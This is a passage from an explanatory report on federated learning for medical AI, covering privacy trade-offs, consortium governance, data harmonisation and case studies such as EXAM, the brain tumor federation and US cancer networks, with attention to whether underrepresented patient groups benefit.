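With the best starting model, adding privacy protection lowered the AUC by 0.051 on average and by 0.059 for the worst group, a small difference. Patients aged 70 or over usually had the lowest scores. The study did not report results by race, so it does not show whether a small racial group would lose more.

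The researchers also tried training only a small set of added parameters, which reduces the total noise. This roughly halved the remaining loss of AUC in the two collections they tested. But the best starting model had been trained on X-rays that were also patient records, and the later privacy guarantee did not cover them. The last row of the table shows how much performance is lost when those patients are protected too.

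Some methods that help small groups also put those groups' privacy at greater risk. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that giving an underrepresented group more emphasis in training can lead a model to memorize more of that group's records. Counting each Native American patient's record nine times, as in the earlier example, could also let each of those patients influence training nine times as much. The network would then have to add more noise or accept a weaker privacy guarantee for them. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) describes a gap in the research on how common fairness methods affect each group's privacy.

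### Choosing protections

The right protections depend on whom the sites trust, who will use the finished model and how many records each site has.

| Concern | Main protection | Remaining risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| The server's operator reads one site's update | Secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption | The finished model can still leak |
| The server's operator alters the model | Each site checks the model before training | The check may miss a subtle change |
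| A site has very few records | Larger batches and more training steps per round, with secure aggregation | Its patients may still be easy to single out |
| A user learns about someone from the finished model | Differential privacy | Accuracy may fall, especially for small groups |

Every network can start with measures that reduce accuracy only slightly, such as large batches, the smallest model that performs well enough, and secure aggregation among at least three sites that do not share their updates. Secure aggregation would have blocked much of the leakage in the 2026 brain scan test. These measures may be enough if only the participating hospitals will use the model and it passes tests for membership inference and memorization. The network should run those tests separately for each group, because a leak that affects one group may not show up in an average.

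Differential privacy is more important if the network will publish the model or let outsiders query it, or if simply being in the training data would reveal something sensitive about a person. The network should train one version of the model without differential privacy and others with several privacy budgets, then run a subgroup test on each. If the small group loses too much accuracy, the network can recruit more sites that serve it, start from a model trained on similar data, or train fewer parameters. It can also accept a larger budget if attacks on the model still fail. Some hospitals will require encryption or differential privacy for high-risk projects regardless of these results.

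The twenty hypothetical hospitals could use a readmission model with few parameters, secure aggregation and a loose privacy budget. Five universities predicting dropout could start with the same setup. If they also built a version only for students who had been in foster care, that version would need stronger protection, because anyone who learned that a student's record was in the training data would also learn that the student had been in care.

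## Setting up a network and judging its results

A federated network takes months of agreements, data matching and testing before its first training round, and most published projects never train across real institutions. Two large international studies have done so, and two US cancer networks are now running. Hardly anyone has reported results by race or sex, so there is still almost no evidence on whether training across real institutions helps the groups missing from a single institution's data.

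### Agreements and review boards

A project team should talk to each hospital's IT and security staff first, because these conversations can take the longest, according to Boutros. In a federation, a hospital runs code written elsewhere and exchanges messages with an outside server, which usually requires exceptions to its security rules. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (2026), from the team behind the FederatedHealth network, reports that firewall settings alone took weeks and that agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct took months.

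The sites then need a written agreement. Boutros recommends that it cover:

- each site's role under data protection law
- who may use the code and the models, and who owns them
- how sites report a leak or a faulty update
- what happens when a patient withdraws consent or a site leaves
- who pays for computing.

The last item matters most to small hospitals. Training runs on the computers of the hospital that holds the records, so that hospital pays for jobs sent by outside researchers. Boutros suggests usage limits or repayment. To serve a missing group, a network can also use the agreement to require every site to record that group's label and report test results for it.

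The next step in setting up a network is to go through review boards. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that 20 institutions trained together. One board covered eight hospitals in Massachusetts, and the other institutions went through their own reviews. Most boards waived the requirement for patient consent.

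### How much oversight a project needs

McWeeney's framework, from Oregon Health & Science University, helps a hospital match its review to a project's risk. The hospital's AI governance committee and its chief information security officer rate the data and the model separately. PHI, genomic data and records of rare conditions are high-risk, while aggregated or synthetic data are low-risk. Models that are complex, like large language models, or that directly affect patient care are high-risk. Simple models for research, administration or quality improvement are low-risk.

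| Data risk | Model risk | AI review | Security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, memorization, resistance to attack | Vetting of administrators, limited access, and encryption or differential privacy |
| High | Low | Memorization, resistance to attack | Vetting of administrators, limited access |
| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, resistance to attack | Limited access, with extra scrutiny of leads and site administrators |
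| Low | Low | Expedited | Limited access |

For example, a simple research model trained on de-identified clinical records gets an expedited review. If the hospitals add genomic data, the data may become high-risk, and the project must show that the model resists attacks and does not memorize records. A large language model that advises doctors and learns from health records and genomic data is high-risk on both counts and needs every check in the first row.

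The readmission model reveals a weakness in the matrix. Its data are high-risk because they include PHI, but the model itself is low-risk because it has few parameters and supports quality improvement. The second row of the table does not include a fairness check, but McWeeney calls for one in the text whenever either risk is high, and a hospital should follow the text. A simple model can miss nine of 12 returning Native American patients as easily as a complex one can. McWeeney offers the matrix as an illustration rather than a validated tool, so hospitals can add a subgroup test to every row.

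### Matching the data

The server averages parameters one by one, so a field must mean the same thing at every site. Suppose the hospitals' *w* multiplies a patient's emergency visits in the past year, but Hospital C counts visits over two years. Its counts will be about twice as high, so its *w* will be about half the right value, and the server will average it with the others without warning.

Fields also need a common scale. EXAM's developers rescaled each value *x* from the medical record to

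$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. If a site did not record a field at all, they filled in the Boston mean, which becomes zero on this scale. This let hospitals with incomplete records take part, but the model then treated all their patients as average Boston patients on that field.

All sites also need to follow the same rule for labeling groups, including for people who report more than one race. If one hospital lists Native American patients separately and another puts them under "other", the network will undercount them and leave some out of its subgroup test.

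When the fields match, Boutros advises the network to lock the definitions, assign version numbers to the data and code, and record those numbers with every model. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a drop in performance came from a change in the patients or a change in a definition.

### Software roles and a trial run

A project should check that its software still has active developers. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) reports that four of eight federated learning systems are no longer viable open-source projects. Hospitals' security teams also found software easier to review when they could read its code, according to *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022), which describes a network spanning six continents.

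NVIDIA's software, McWeeney's example, has four roles: project administrator, organization administrator, lead and member. Each person should get only the access their role requires. Leads and organization administrators are likely to disagree about custom code. The lead at the site that developed the model wants to send new code whenever the model needs a change, but an administrator at another site may see that code as a threat to the hospital's records. If the network bans custom code, every change has to wait for staff at each site to install it.

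Boutros recommends starting with two sites and public or synthetic data that both sites can inspect. The team can plant faults in one site's copy, such as missing values or a shifted distribution, and see whether the software catches them. The team should begin with simple models, which make faults easier to trace, and then try larger ones. A project concerned about a group missing from the training data could also give 2 percent of the synthetic patients a different link between past visits and later returns, then check that its subgroup test detects the difference.

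### Training, testing and upkeep

Once training starts, the network needs to track each site's results as well as the average. Boutros proposes a regular fairness audit that reports performance for every site and group. The audit would flag sites that contribute rare cases but get poor results, and the server would stop combining updates if a performance gap exceeded a set limit.

Such a limit works only with enough cases. If a model's true sensitivity for a group is 80 percent, a test on 12 cases has a standard error of 11.5 percentage points, so a limit of 10 points would often stop training by chance. With 240 cases, the standard error is 2.6 points.

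With one training step per round, federation matches pooling, so each rare case counts in full even if each site sees such an event only once or twice. Boutros's warning that federation cannot combine these events to correct the imbalance is therefore too strong. But sites cannot shuffle their rare cases together, and a site's one or two cases may have little effect during long local training. A network with very rare events should therefore try shorter local training.

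Each site sets aside some records for testing before training begins. If 20 hospitals like the hypothetical one each reserve a fifth of their records, they will have about 48 returns by Native American patients to test on. They can add up their counts to calculate an overall sensitivity. If the model finds 36 of the 48, its sensitivity is 75 percent, give or take about 12 points. AUC is harder to combine, because each hospital can compare its patients only with one another. Averaging the hospitals' AUCs therefore measures how well the model ranks patients within the same hospital, but not how well it ranks patients from different hospitals.

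Each site needs its own test. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025), a follow-up to the brain tumor study, notes that such models still struggle at new hospitals with different scanners and patients.

After release, the network has to monitor the model, install security updates and handle withdrawals. If a patient withdraws consent, the network may have to return to an earlier version of the model and retrain it without that patient's records. Boutros advises rehearsing this. Staff should document the whole system, because losing one expert can force a site to leave the network. If the site that leaves treats most of the missing group, the network should repeat its subgroup test before releasing another version.

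### EXAM and oxygen need in COVID-19

EXAM predicts how much oxygen a patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at an emergency department. It uses the first chest X-ray and about 20 items from the medical record, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. NVIDIA organized the study and recruited institutions on four continents between March and May 2020. After 140 training runs, the team released the model at the end of October.

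The sites contributed very unequal shares of the 16,148 cases. The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists 2,994 cases at the largest site and 24 at the smallest. The ten smallest sites together supplied 9 percent of the cases.

Dayan and colleagues compared EXAM with models that each site trained alone. The table gives average AUCs for predicting oxygen treatment at 24 hours.

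| Patients tested | Single-site models | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own | 0.795 | 0.920 |
| All sites' | 0.667 | 0.920 |

Small sites gained a lot. At one site where almost all cases were mild, EXAM did better than the local model on the two severe cases and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that sites with very few severe cases can benefit, although two patients are weak evidence.

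The study did not compare EXAM with a model trained on pooled data, so it shows the value of learning from more hospitals but not whether federation matched pooling. The researchers also tested EXAM at three other hospitals. At the largest, it identified 95 percent of the patients who died or needed a ventilator within 24 hours and correctly ruled out 88.2 percent of the others. This was a fairly easy test, because all three hospitals were in Massachusetts and shared a review board with five of the training hospitals.

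Dayan and colleagues suggest that a group with few patients in one region may have many in another. But their results section compares only hospitals, and patients with and without COVID-19, and has no figures by race, sex or world region. Those figures would be hard to add now because the records stayed at the hospitals, which the researchers acknowledge limits later analysis. Organizers of a network who want subgroup results need to plan for them before training.

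The labels could also reflect unequal care. EXAM learned from how much oxygen patients received, which may differ from how much they needed. If doctors gave one group too little, the model would learn to underestimate that group's need.

### The brain tumor federation

Pati and colleagues trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, on MRI scans. Their total of 71 sites and 6,314 patients combines sites that took part in three different ways.

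| Role | Sites | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model at their own site | 49 | 5,493 |
| Supplied scans through a public collection | 16 | 231 |
| Tested the model only | 6 | 590 |

The 49 training sites also set aside a fifth of their patients for testing.

The researchers compared the final model with their starting model, trained on the 231 public cases. On the patients the sites set aside, the final model's Dice score was 33 percent higher for the tumor core, the part that surgeons target, and 16 percent higher for the whole tumor. At the six test-only sites, the gains were 27 and 16 percent.

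A preliminary model, built with 2,471 patients from 35 sites, was far better than the starting model, but more than doubling the number of patients brought no significant further gain on scans from outside the training group. The final model did not differ significantly from a combination of models that the four largest sites had trained separately. However, those four sites had begun with the public starting model, so their models already had some benefit from other hospitals' scans.

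An average score can hide poor results at a small site. Site 48 had 46 patients, and some of its tumor outlines were wrong. The model scored poorly there throughout training, but the overall score barely moved, and the researchers discovered the problem only afterwards. They describe the stable overall score as robustness to bad data, but it also means the model could do badly for a small group of patients without anyone noticing.

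The published results are broken down by part of the tumor, but not by patients' race, sex or region. The network extended beyond rich countries, and the paper's co-authors include staff of hospitals in Nigeria and Ecuador. Pati and colleagues mention that patients in low-income regions may have more advanced disease at diagnosis, so the lack of regional results is a missed opportunity.

### The Cancer AI Alliance

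The Cancer AI Alliance launched its federated platform in October 2025. Its members are four cancer centers: Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, Johns Hopkins in Baltimore and Fred Hutch in Seattle. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other technology organizations provide money and technical help. Dana-Farber announced eight projects and data on more than one million patients.

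The centers de-identify records before training, so if the records meet HIPAA's standard, that law does not force the centers to federate.

Researchers were testing the pilot projects in early 2026. One team at Fred Hutch wants to predict which patients with cancer in their bones need early radiation to prevent fractures. The team designs the model on local records and sends it to the other centers. Each center trains it on about 70 percent of its records and tests it on the rest. Other pilots look at why only some patients respond to immunotherapy. *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2025) describes a pilot on rare brain tumors.

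The first public result was a graph comparing patients' survival on two lung cancer drugs, using data from all four centers. An AI tool produced it within seconds in a demonstration, and a Fred Hutch researcher said traditional methods would have taken months. GeekWire quoted a scientist from the institute that built the tool as saying nobody had run that analysis across the four centers before. But the graph is a statistical summary, and producing it was closer to remote analysis than to jointly training a model.

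In March 2026 the bone cancer team hoped to have a model running within a few months. The alliance had planned to add centers within a year of the launch, but in April The ASCO Post's *AI As Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care* still listed four. None of these accounts gives performance figures for a trained model, overall or by group.

### The National Cancer Institute's network

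The National Cancer Institute (NCI) began with a three-party pilot that included Oregon Health & Science University and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. According to NCI's *Federated Learning*, the institute tested connections in 2025 with the University of Hawaii, Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida and Wake Forest in North Carolina. In 2026 it is funding Moffitt, Wake Forest, the Medical University of South Carolina and the University of Texas in Houston to adapt MedGemma, a medical AI model built on Google's Gemma 3, with the aim of matching cancer patients with clinical trials.

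The centers exchange adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, instead of the whole model. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large grid of parameters *W* unchanged and trains two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million parameters. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter has 65,536 parameters, or 0.4 percent as many. Training therefore needs fewer computing resources, and the updates are much smaller.

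Averaging an adapter's two parts, *B* and *A*, separately can give a different result from averaging their products. Suppose *B* and *A* are single numbers, 2 and 1 at one center and 4 and 3 at another. The products are 2 and 12, which average 7, but the separate averages are 3 and 2, whose product is 6. The network therefore has to choose between averaging the parts, which keeps the update small, and averaging the products, which matches what each center learned. NCI's public description does not specify its method.

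The members are also working on a membership agreement, bylaws and standard model cards, which describe each model's purpose, data needs and performance. In a September notice, NCI (2026) reports that the consortium now covers six uses in cancer care. The notice also advertises a talk on deployment times and failures. Neither NCI account gives performance results for the MedGemma project. A subgroup test would be especially useful for that project, because a matching tool that works poorly for some patients could keep them out of trials.

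### How many studies reach real hospitals

In the latest systematic review, *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, Shi, Li and Cai (2026) found that 6 of 68 federated studies (8.8 percent) trained models across real institutions. Twelve of the 68 tested their models on outside data.

Reviews of other fields report similar or lower rates of real-world use, depending on what they count. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* cites a review in which 10 of 107 health care studies reported deployment in real clinical settings. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* cites another that found real clinical applications in 5.2 percent of 612 studies. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026) puts the share at 13 percent of 38 studies.

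*Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (2026) found that 9 of 22 studies used real data from several sites, though this does not guarantee that they used a real network. Only six tested their model at a new site or on other outside data, and none explicitly reported a formal subgroup or fairness analysis.

The number of hospitals with the software installed can also overstate how much federated training a network has done. The German network RACOON has its software at all 38 of the country's university hospitals, but its published federated training used 582 lung scans from six sites. The CODA network covers eight hospitals and 1.09 million patients. It has run statistical analyses on real data at three of the hospitals, but its federated learning demonstration was a simulation.

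*Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos and Keane, 2026) proposes a six-level scale from simulation to routine operation, modeled on the one for self-driving cars. Researchers would have to state their study's level in the abstract, which would make inflated claims easier to spot. However, a high level would not show that the data included the right patients.

### Who joins and who stays out

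The Cancer AI Alliance will probably add more people from missing groups without raising their share of the data by much. If a group made up 0.5 percent of its million patients, the alliance would have records of 5,000 people, enough for many models. But two of its four members are in Massachusetts and New York, which already supplied much of the data in the 2020 audit of medical AI, and none is in Alaska, New Mexico, Oklahoma or South Dakota. Dana-Farber calls the data "diverse and representative" but gives no breakdown by race, income or where patients live. Fred Hutch says more narrowly that the data represent cancer patients at academic centers. The data do include older and sicker people whom clinical trials often exclude.

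NCI's network has a wider geographic spread. Florida did not appear in the 2020 audit. Hawaii has many Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander residents, though its university is not among the centers funded for the 2026 project. Both networks still depend on large cancer centers and university hospitals. Rural or uninsured patients who never reach one will be missing from the data, even if more such centers join.

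Small hospitals may have the most to gain from federated learning. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals and found that significant improvements were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Federation raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a neural network but only 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

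Cost and staffing keep many of these hospitals out. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* explains that every site needs staff to run, fix and check training jobs, whereas one engineer could do this work in a central system. *Federated Learning in Public Health* (2025) also lists unequal access to computers and a lack of support in poorer areas. In the brain tumor study, 88 percent of the sites that described their equipment used a dedicated workstation.

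The organizers in that study also helped sites by giving them all the same software for preparing scans, labeling tumors and training. The software drafted tumor outlines for doctors to correct. The organizers also held live sessions to explain the rules. Of the sites that answered a survey afterwards, 96 percent called the written instructions for preparing data essential. Grants like NCI's can pay for staff. McWeeney suggests that the most experienced site lead AI reviews for the consortium, so that small hospitals don't have to build their own process. Small hospitals should still have a vote on the review committee, since the lead site may know little about their patients.

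Networks could also shut out small hospitals if they choose members by how much each improves the model's overall performance. Dayan and colleagues and Pati and colleagues both want ways to measure how much each site improves the global model, partly to help select sites. If that measure is overall performance, a hospital that serves a small group will seem to add almost nothing. At the hypothetical hospital, raising sensitivity for Native American patients from 25 to 75 percent would raise overall sensitivity by only 0.6 percentage points, because they account for 12 of 1,000 returns. A network should measure each site's effect on the missing group separately.

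### Checking a claim that federation improved representation

A hospital, university or funder can put these questions to anyone who says that a network made a model more representative:

1. **How many institutions trained the model?** Leave out those that only installed the software, supplied public data or tested the result. If the researchers divided one data set into artificial sites, the study was a simulation.
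2. **Which group was missing, and from what population?** Ask for its share of the training data and its number of cases before and after federation, along with its share of the people the model will serve. A total number of patients or countries does not answer this.
3. **Did institutions that serve the group take part in training?** Check how many of its records they used, and whether they dropped any because of missing labels or privacy rules.
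4. **What did the researchers compare the model with?** A comparison with each site's own model shows whether joining helped. Only a comparison with a pooled model, trained on the same records, shows what federation itself gained or lost.
5. **How well does the model work for the group?** Look for sensitivity, false alarms and margins of error. An overall AUC or an average across hospitals is not enough.
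6. **Did the group's own results improve?** Suppose sensitivity falls from 60 to 58 percent for the group and from 80 to 68 percent for everyone else. The gap has halved, but the model is worse for both.
7. **Are the labels right for the group?** If doctors often missed the disease in these patients, a model can repeat their mistakes and still score well.
8. **Did anyone test the model where the group gets care?** The test should use new patients, and those hospitals or schools should be able to run the model and act on its results.
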